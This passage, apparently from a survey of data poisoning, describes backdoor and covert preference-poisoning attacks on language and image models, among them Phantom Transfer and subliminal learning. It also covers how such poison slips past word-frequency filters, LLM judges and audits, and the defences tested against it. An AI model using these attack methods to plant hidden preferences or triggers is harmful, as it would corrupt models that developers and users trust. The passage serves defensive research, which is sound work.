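Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank sets the number of additional weights. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf. Afterwards, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights.

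How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The 50% figure comes from testing the student with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, which identified it as Qwen. Without any system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves 13% of the time.

Training all of a model's weights can also produce the effect, so the claim that it is a product of LoRA may be too strong. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, on number lists from a teacher that had been told to answer in German. In all nine runs, the student began to answer in German when a prompt contained the trigger. In six of them it later stopped completely, which happened in none of nine comparable LoRA runs. The effect therefore seems less stable when all the weights are trained, but the two sets of runs also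 used different learning rates, which might explain part of the difference.

### Phantom Transfer and data filters

An effect that needs number lists and a teacher copied from the victim's model would be of little use to an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that something similar works with ordinary instructions and across different models. The researchers told a teacher model to be brief and to feel positively about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), then had it answer 52,000 everyday requests, such as explaining a technical term or rewriting a sentence. They removed every answer that mentioned or visibly favoured the target. The remaining answers look like plain, short replies.

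Models fine-tuned on these answers often named the target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. Models fine-tuned on answers the same teacher wrote without the instruction almost never did. The attack worked when Gemma-3 wrote the data and GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on it, although number lists had failed to work between unrelated models.

The researchers first tested their filters on a standard backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught 100% of the poisoned examples, but the results on the new data were very different.

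| Filter | Standard backdoor caught | Clean answers flagged | Phantom Transfer data caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1% to 5.1% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Word frequencies, compared with clean answers from the same teacher | – | – | 4.3% to 5.4% |
| Judge told the target and how the attack works | – | – | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The word-frequency filter flagged at most 1.5 percentage points more of the poisoned data than of the clean data, and the ordinary judge flagged less of the poisoned data than of the clean data. The judges failed partly because they were GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had already used to remove suspicious answers while making the data. An attacker can also filter the data this way, but the test does not show how well a different judge would perform.

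The datasets in these tests were also entirely poisoned, so no filter could reduce the poisoned share. A filter that removed 90% of the answers would leave 5,200, all still from the biased teacher. This makes the test much harder than filtering a normal dataset in which poison is a minority.

Rewriting the data avoids that problem, because it changes every answer. The researchers had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase the whole dataset. The table gives the share of 50 questions on which the fine-tuned model named the exact target. The first column of results is a comparison in which they removed a random 10% of the data.

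| Target and model | Random 10% removed | Filtered by the informed judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism, GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan, GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin, GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Catholicism, GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan, GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin, GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
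| United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

On average, paraphrasing reduced the effect from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to about 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. It nearly removed one preference and seemed to strengthen another, although differences of a few points mean little with 50 questions. Since part of the effect remained after a different model reworded the answers, some of the signal must be in the content of the answers.

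Detectors that look for clusters or outliers among the examples' representations did not stop the attack either. Draganov and colleagues even trained a classifier on samples of the poison to tell whether an answer was clean or poisoned for one of the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. Removing every answer it classified as poisoned stopped the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other targets.

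Weak evidence of poisoning can add up across a dataset even if each example contains almost none. Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of clean answers and 6% of poisoned ones. A filter based on this phrase would flag poisoned answers at most one percentage point more often than clean ones. But among 50,000 poisoned answers, the phrase would appear in about 3,000 instead of the expected 2,500, a difference of roughly ten standard deviations. A developer who has clean answers to the same requests could therefore detect that the dataset is unusual, but not whether a particular answer is poisoned. Fine-tuning also combines evidence from the whole dataset, which is probably why a model can learn a preference that no single answer expresses.

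None of the defences in this study used the loss. The answers are short, sensible and written by an ordinary language model, so their losses are probably close to those of clean answers from the same teacher. A loss filter would therefore probably fail as well, but this is an inference, and confirming it would require measuring the losses.

The attack has other limits:

- **Poisoned share.** Its strength depended on the share of poisoned data. With Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in clean data should therefore weaken it, unlike the gibberish backdoor, where the number of poisoned documents mattered.
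- **Type of request.** With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, the model named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to less open requests, the rate was below 20%.
- **Short answers.** All the data taught the model to be concise, so the attack suits only developers who want that. Longer answers would give the teacher more room to express the preference, but also give a filter more to examine.
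- **Predictability.** On one set of answers favouring Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 6% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model will train on the data cannot rely on success.

The researchers also did not test whether people can spot the poisoned answers, and they do not know which features carry the preference. When they produced the preference by altering the teacher's internal activations instead of by instructing it, the answers openly favoured the target, yet the students usually learned less from them. The researchers describe this result as confusing.

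### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data weakens Phantom Transfer and makes little difference to the gibberish backdoor, but it strengthens the poison in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues mentioned earlier.

The main experiment combines subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, and Qwen3-8B never answered in German after being fine-tuned on them alone. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A student model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

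More training does not explain the change. The student still answered in English after the same number of updates on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Even with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. The student never answered in German when the lists were all poisoned or all clean.

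The effect also occurs without a teacher. In an image experiment, the researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, none with the patch. The researchers then tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network misread it.

| Added clean data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network read as 7 |
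|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 digits from 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 digits from 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

For patched digits from 0 to 4, the network almost always answered "7", with or without the added clean data. So the attack already worked on the kinds of digit the attacker had poisoned, and the clean data made it spread to the others. As in the earlier cooking-question example, the trigger was the only thing left that could explain the wrong answers once the clean data was added.

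Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression that has two possible explanations for the unwanted trait, the task and the trigger. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task (continuing a list of numbers) and *g* the part it attributes to the trigger (the name Michael). On the poisoned examples, both are present and should add up to 1. On the clean examples, only the task is present and the trait should be 0. Training also penalizes any departure from the original model. The student therefore minimises

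*n*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *r* *n*<sub>c</sub>*t*² + *a* *t*² + *c* *g*².

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *r* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* are the penalties for fitting the data by changing the student's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. *a* is assumed to be much smaller than *c* because the task is a much larger part of the prompt than the trigger, which is a name, so a small change in how the student responds to the task is enough to fit the data.

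At the minimum, the part attributed to the trigger is

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *r* *n*<sub>c</sub>)).

With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Resemblance (*r*) | Part attributed to the trigger (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
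| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

Without clean data, the penalty is 50 for linking the trait to the task and 1,500 for linking it to the trigger, so the model links it almost entirely to the task. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, so the trait doesn't appear in them. Adding more poisoned examples doesn't shift the link to the trigger, because they always contain both features. Clean examples raise the penalty for linking the trait to the task from *a* to *a* + *r* *n*<sub>c</sub>. With 100,000 clean examples, that penalty is 100,050, and linking the trait to the trigger has the lower penalty.

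The pattern in *g* fits several results, although its values do not predict the percentage of German answers. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions, which corresponds to an *r* near 0, reduced German answers to 0%. Removing the names from every prompt also gave 0%, as expected with no trigger present. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

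The regression predicts that poison alone will never be enough, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The regression also leaves out the optimizer, yet the backdoor never appeared when the researchers used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a version of Adam. All the language-model experiments fine-tuned small models on purpose-built data, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

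A supplier's 5,000 examples may plant a backdoor when the developer mixes them with similar data from elsewhere, even if they had no visible effect on a trial model. Running the trial on the mixture would be more realistic, but it would reveal the backdoor only if the test prompts happened to contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify an example's source, such as a supplier's own template or tag, before combining datasets. They have not tested this, and it would not remove a trigger that is part of the request itself, such as a name.

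## What to do when corrupted examples cannot be found

A developer who can't find the corrupted examples can still limit how far a few of them can change the model, test the finished model for unwanted behaviour, or repair it once such behaviour appears. Some of the limits are mathematically proven, but the proofs cover only fairly small attacks, and the methods that provide them usually reduce accuracy or speed.

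### A vote among models trained on separate data

If each example can affect only one of many models, a few bad examples can't overturn a clear majority vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee:

1. Compute a hash of each example, a number that depends only on that example's content. For images, they added up the pixel values.
2. Use the hash to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
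3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Let every model vote on each new input, and output the class with the most votes.

Inserting or removing an example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 30 models vote "dog" and 15 vote "cat". Each vote that moves from "dog" to "cat" narrows the lead by two, so after seven changes "dog" still leads by 23 to 22. An eighth would put "cat" ahead, so the prediction tolerates seven inserted or removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because its new content may hash to a different part.

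The proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it, so it covers clean-label poisoning and any other corruption that a filter would miss.

To tolerate 250 inserted examples, the number in the gibberish attack, the vote needs a lead of at least 500. If exactly 500 models all agreed, 250 changed votes would produce a tie, so a guarantee that holds however ties are broken needs more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data. The next table shows how such splitting affects accuracy. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

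| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both the tolerance and the accuracy. A network trained on only 200 pictures makes many mistakes, so the votes are split among more classes and the winning class's lead shrinks. Even with 50 models, a developer would give up more than 20 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training, in return for a guarantee against nine pictures, fewer than the 20 used in the Checkerboard attack described earlier. That attack also succeeded with a single picture, which suggests that the proof's worst-case assumption is plausible.

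The guarantee is much stronger if only the labels can be wrong. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. That would help against a dishonest annotator, but 392 labels are 0.8% of the dataset, far below the error rates of carelessly labelled collections.

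Training many models need not take longer than training one, since the total amount of data is the same. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used narrower networks for the smaller parts of the data. Training 16 of them on 1.3 million small photographs took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network. But all 16 must process every new picture, so classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15. Wang and Feizi also point out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

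Later work has improved the guarantee without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models in a fixed pattern, which raises the number of changes the proof covers. The trade-off may be unavoidable, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models learn from as little data as possible.

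### Guarantees for generated text

Unlike a classifier, which makes one choice per input, a language model chooses every token, and each choice affects the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that the attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, a guarantee that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output.

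Validity, meaning that the output is harmless, is easier to guarantee than an unchanged output. Suppose 100 models vote on two harmless words and a harmful one, which get 60, 35 and 5 votes respectively. An attacker who moves 13 votes from the first word to the second changes the output, but it is still harmless. To make the harmful word win, the attacker has to move at least 29 votes to it, leaving the words with 33, 33 and 34.

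In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each part, and had the copies vote on each tool call. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The maximum for 500 models is about 250, so the copies must have agreed almost unanimously. A guarantee of stable output does not make the output correct, and the vote picked the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

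The copies probably agreed because they started from the same model and each trained on only 100 examples. If that model already contained a backdoor, all 500 copies would inherit it, and the guarantee would not apply. Extending the method to pretraining looks impractical because splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves only 520 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

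Speed is another obstacle. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay, but would require enough hardware to run all 500 at once. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models share the rest, made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

With preference data, Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 models, so the vote can tolerate fewer than ten changed training examples. For Gemma2-2B, the basic voting guarantee covered the first token of the answer for 86% of prompts when one example was changed, and for 10% when nine were.

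Voting also helped against an attack that poisoned far more data than the guarantee covers. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data so that models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. Each of the 20 trained on a twentieth of the data, with the same share of poisoned examples, so it may have seen too few of them for the attack to work. It may also have learned less from the preference data in general, poisoned or not.

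*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a different kind of proof, which limits the probability that an attack changes anything. It applies to a method that adjusts a language model over several rounds using people's preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With four times as many users, the attacker needs twice as many preferences, but these are half as large a share of the total.

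### Agreement between sources

Counting bad examples doesn't help when an entire source is bad. Suppose one supplier provides 5,000 poisoned examples, and a developer assigns them by hash to 500 parts. Each part gets about ten, so the attacker may control every vote. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, therefore keep each source's data together:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the same base model on each source's data.
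2. Give all the copies the same prompt, and generate a new answer token by token, using only what the copies agree on.
3. Do this for every prompt in the combined data, replacing the original answers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The simplest agreement rule takes the lowest probability that any copy gives to each token, then scales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, one source has taught its copy to favour pandas, while the other has left the base model's preferences unchanged.

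| Next word | First copy | Second copy and base model | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

Averaging the copies keeps half of the increase for "panda". Taking the lowest probability keeps a smaller part, which comes from the rescaling. A stricter rule changes the base model's probability for a token only if every copy changed it in the same direction. Here the second copy changed no probabilities, so "panda" stays at 0.10.

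The method assumes that the developer knows which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Two suppliers who both bought answers from the same biased model would break the second assumption, because both sets of answers would contain the same bias.

Narang and colleagues tested the method on visible poison, on subliminal learning and on data that led to unsafe medical advice. They report that it suppressed the unwanted behaviour in each case and kept what the sources had in common, such as ending every answer with a joke. The subliminal test used number lists containing hidden preferences for pandas or eagles, so it is weak evidence of how the method would handle Phantom Transfer, where the preference comes through ordinary answers. But the approach suits that attack in principle, since it doesn't require anyone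 to recognise a poisoned answer. The final model is also no slower than an ordinary one, unlike a vote among hundreds of models.

### Limits from privacy and from gradients

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. Its basic form guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A model with a backdoor is one such outcome, so the guarantee also limits how much one poisoned example can raise the probability of a backdoor.

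The limit weakens quickly as poisoned examples are added, because their factors multiply. With *n* poisoned examples, the probability can grow by a factor of up to e<sup>*n*ε</sup>. If ε is 0.1 and clean training would produce the unwanted behaviour with a probability of 0.1%, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 0.11%, and ten can raise it to at most 0.27%. With 100, the factor is about 22,000, so the calculated limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Keeping the factor below 10 for 250 examples would require an ε of about 0.009.

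To achieve a given ε, the trainer usually clips each example's gradient separately, instead of the whole batch's, and adds random noise to the sum. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The limit is for the worst possible attack, so private training may stop a weaker attack even where the proof no longer applies.

SEVER (Diakonikolas et al., 2019) removes suspicious examples in much the same way as the spectral-signature method, but uses each example's gradient instead of its representation.

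Levine and Feizi note that SEVER's proof makes assumptions about the clean data, mainly that the gradients of clean examples don't vary too much in any direction. Suppose their variance is 1 in every direction and 1% of the examples are poisoned, with gradients at a distance *d* from the clean average. The poison adds about 0.01*d*² to the variance in its direction. At a distance of 10, it roughly doubles the variance, which is easy to notice. Poison much closer may go unnoticed, but it shifts the average gradient by less than 0.01 × 10, or 0.1.

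A limit on the average gradient protects the model's overall performance, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which barely affects that performance. The assumption that clean examples have similar gradients fails for data with rare classes or unusual documents, whose gradients may differ from the rest as much as poisoned examples' gradients do.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for the unwanted behaviour instead of the examples that caused it. Draganov and colleagues audited models they had fine-tuned on Phantom Transfer data favouring Ronald Reagan. They asked the models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong with the answers. GPT-5 flagged the answers as suspicious in 100% of the evaluations of the poisoned model and 30% of those of a clean one.

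A single suspicious result is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of the models flagged in one evaluation would be poisoned. Repeating the evaluation helps if the auditor knows how often a clean model is flagged. In 20 evaluations, the clean model would be flagged about six times and the poisoned one 20 times. The test also made poisoning easier to detect, because its questions about favourites were close to the behaviour that the poisoned data had trained into the model.

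Two other audits worked less well. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a judge reads the conversation, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores. The researchers also started the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let the model continue, with mixed results.

Direct questions and prepared openings both did much worse on a backdoored version, which favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. An auditor would have to mention Reagan and ask about religion in the same prompt, and would have no reason to connect the two.

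A developer who has the model from before fine-tuning can also compare its activations, or inner representations, with those of the finished model. The developer runs both models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which cancels out whatever the two have in common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such a comparison can reveal traces of fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

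Draganov and colleagues recommend, as a next step, comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but they did not try this on their own attack. Harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, so an auditor has to work out which differences the intended data explain. A second model fine-tuned on trusted data for the same task would help. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, the model carries the effects both before and after fine-tuning, and subtracting one set of activations from the other may hide them.

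An auditor can examine an image classifier one class at a time. Iwahana and colleagues do this by looking at shifts in the network's representations. Other detectors search for the smallest change to the pictures that makes the network assign them to the class, or for the input that the network assigns to the class most confidently. They then flag any class whose result differs markedly from the others.

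Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, explain why backdoor detectors that look for a class with an unusually high score can fail. When few pictures are poisoned, the trigger may work but raise the target class's score too little to stand out. A clean class can also score high because its pictures are distinctive. Suppose most classes score 5, a clean class of distinctive road signs scores 9, and the target class scores 8, of which 3 comes from the trigger. The detector would flag the road signs and miss the backdoor.

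Yang and colleagues' remedy uses a few clean pictures of each class to identify its normal features, and penalizes the search for relying on them. Ideally, every clean class would then score 0 and the target class would score 3. The method improved several detectors on three image datasets, and Yang and colleagues report promising results against an attack designed to defeat it. It doesn't need the classifier's training data, so the buyer of a finished classifier could use it. A language model has no short list of classes to examine in this way.

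### Tracing the behaviour to the data

After an audit finds an unwanted behaviour, the developer can look for the training examples that caused it. An influence estimate approximates how much each example changed the model's loss on a particular output. A simple version uses the gradient of the loss on the example, *g*, and on the unwanted output, *h*. Training on the example at learning rate η changes the loss on that output by about −η(*g* · *h*). With *g* = (2, 1), *h* = (3, −1) and η = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.05, so the example made the output more likely.

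Other estimates approximate what would happen if the developer removed one example and trained again. These can miss a backdoor with many planted examples. If an attacker plants 250 documents and about 125 are enough to create the backdoor, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each appears harmless. The developer has to estimate the influence of groups of examples, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

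A correct estimate of influence can also point to clean data. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the model learned the backdoor only after the researchers added clean examples, so those examples did influence the behaviour. With Phantom Transfer, the effect is probably spread thinly over thousands of answers. Tracing is most useful when it leads to a source, because the developer can then remove everything from that source without identifying each poisoned example.

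### Unlearning, further training and retraining

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) reports that existing methods did not undo poisoning in image classifiers or language models.

One common approach is to raise the loss on the examples the model should forget. This may not be enough against the gibberish attack, because the loss on the random tokens stays high anyway, and raising it further won't necessarily break the link between the trigger and gibberish. Anti-Backdoor Learning had more success with a similar step, but its poisoned pictures had a very low loss, and it applied the step during the original training.

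Models trained on separate parts of the data are easier to correct. The developer can remove an example completely by deleting it and retraining only the model that used it. If there are 500 models and an investigation finds 38 poisoned examples, at most 38 models need retraining.

Further safety training doesn't require a list of bad examples, but it has to elicit the planted behaviour to correct it. Souly and colleagues could weaken their language-switching backdoor because they knew the trigger and trained against it directly. If a developer doesn't know the trigger, the safety-training prompts probably won't contain it, so the training will do little to correct the model's response to it. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in language models can persist through safety training.

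Developers of image classifiers have tried more specialised repairs. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures and then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. I-BAU repeatedly searches for changes to the input that cause errors and trains the model to resist them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on backdoor defences, tested both methods with their default settings. On CIFAR-100, NAD often gave a usable compromise between stopping the attack and preserving accuracy. On ImageNet, both methods severely reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

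The most dependable repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning and train again on other data. This is usually practical for fine-tuning, because the checkpoint is the pretrained model. A developer who replaces the whole fine-tuning dataset doesn't need to know which examples were bad.

Pretraining is harder to repeat. If 250 planted documents are spread evenly over a run, the first appears after about 0.4% of it, so almost every checkpoint has been trained on some poison. A checkpoint might still be usable if it was trained on too few planted documents to learn the behaviour. At 30% of the run, the model would have been trained on about 75, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. The developer could remove the source of the poison, resume from there and repeat the other 70% of the training. But the safe number depends on the behaviour, and passing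 a test for the known trigger doesn't rule out others.

### How to judge a claimed defence

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025, and ran more than 3,000 experiments on images. They found that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get round it, for only about 58% of the proposed defences. A mathematical guarantee covers every attacker within its limits, including those who know how the defence works. To test a defence without such a guarantee, a researcher has to design an attack against it, and if the researcher makes little effort, the attack's failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

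The number of poisoned examples matters too. Researchers most often poison 1% or 5% of the data, and only about 5% of the papers tried 0.5%. Even 0.5% of a 50,000-picture dataset is 250 pictures, over ten times as many as Checkerboard used. Papers should state the number as well as the percentage, because either may determine whether an attack works.

When few examples are poisoned, a paper needs to report how often the attack succeeds both with and without the defence. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, attacks against the spectral signatures defence succeeded 41% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was. The defence didn't necessarily work better at the lower poisoning rate, since the attacks may have been weaker even without it.

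A single training run can also mislead. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, with BadNets poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean pictures was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. Suppose one defence always leaves an attack success rate of 10%, while another stops the attack completely in nine runs and fails completely in the tenth. Both average 10%, but a developer who trains a large model only once would risk complete failure with the second. Reporting the spread of results and the worst run would reveal this difference.

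Attack success is also hard to interpret without accuracy on clean data. The next table shows more of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and network types. Metasift and AIBD are two of the other defences compared.

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
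| I-BAU | 24.6% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 53.6% | 69.1% |

AIBD stops every attack but leaves a network that misclassifies more than 96% of ordinary pictures. The ranking of defences changes with the dataset. On ImageNet, Metasift kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% and reduced attack success to 1% or less, while the other defences either failed to stop the attacks or ruined the network's accuracy. About 73% of the papers relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where such differences would not show up.

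These results may understate how well some defences work, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings throughout. Tuning the settings for each attack, as Zhao and Wressnegger did for Anti-Backdoor Learning, may overstate it. The experiments also cover only images, so they can't show which defences would work for language models.

Only about 5% of the papers reported running time, and some defences in the new experiments had not finished after ten hours. Most papers also didn't discuss what happens when a developer applies the defence to clean data. This matters because a developer rarely knows whether an attack has taken place, and the defence reduces accuracy and uses computation either way.
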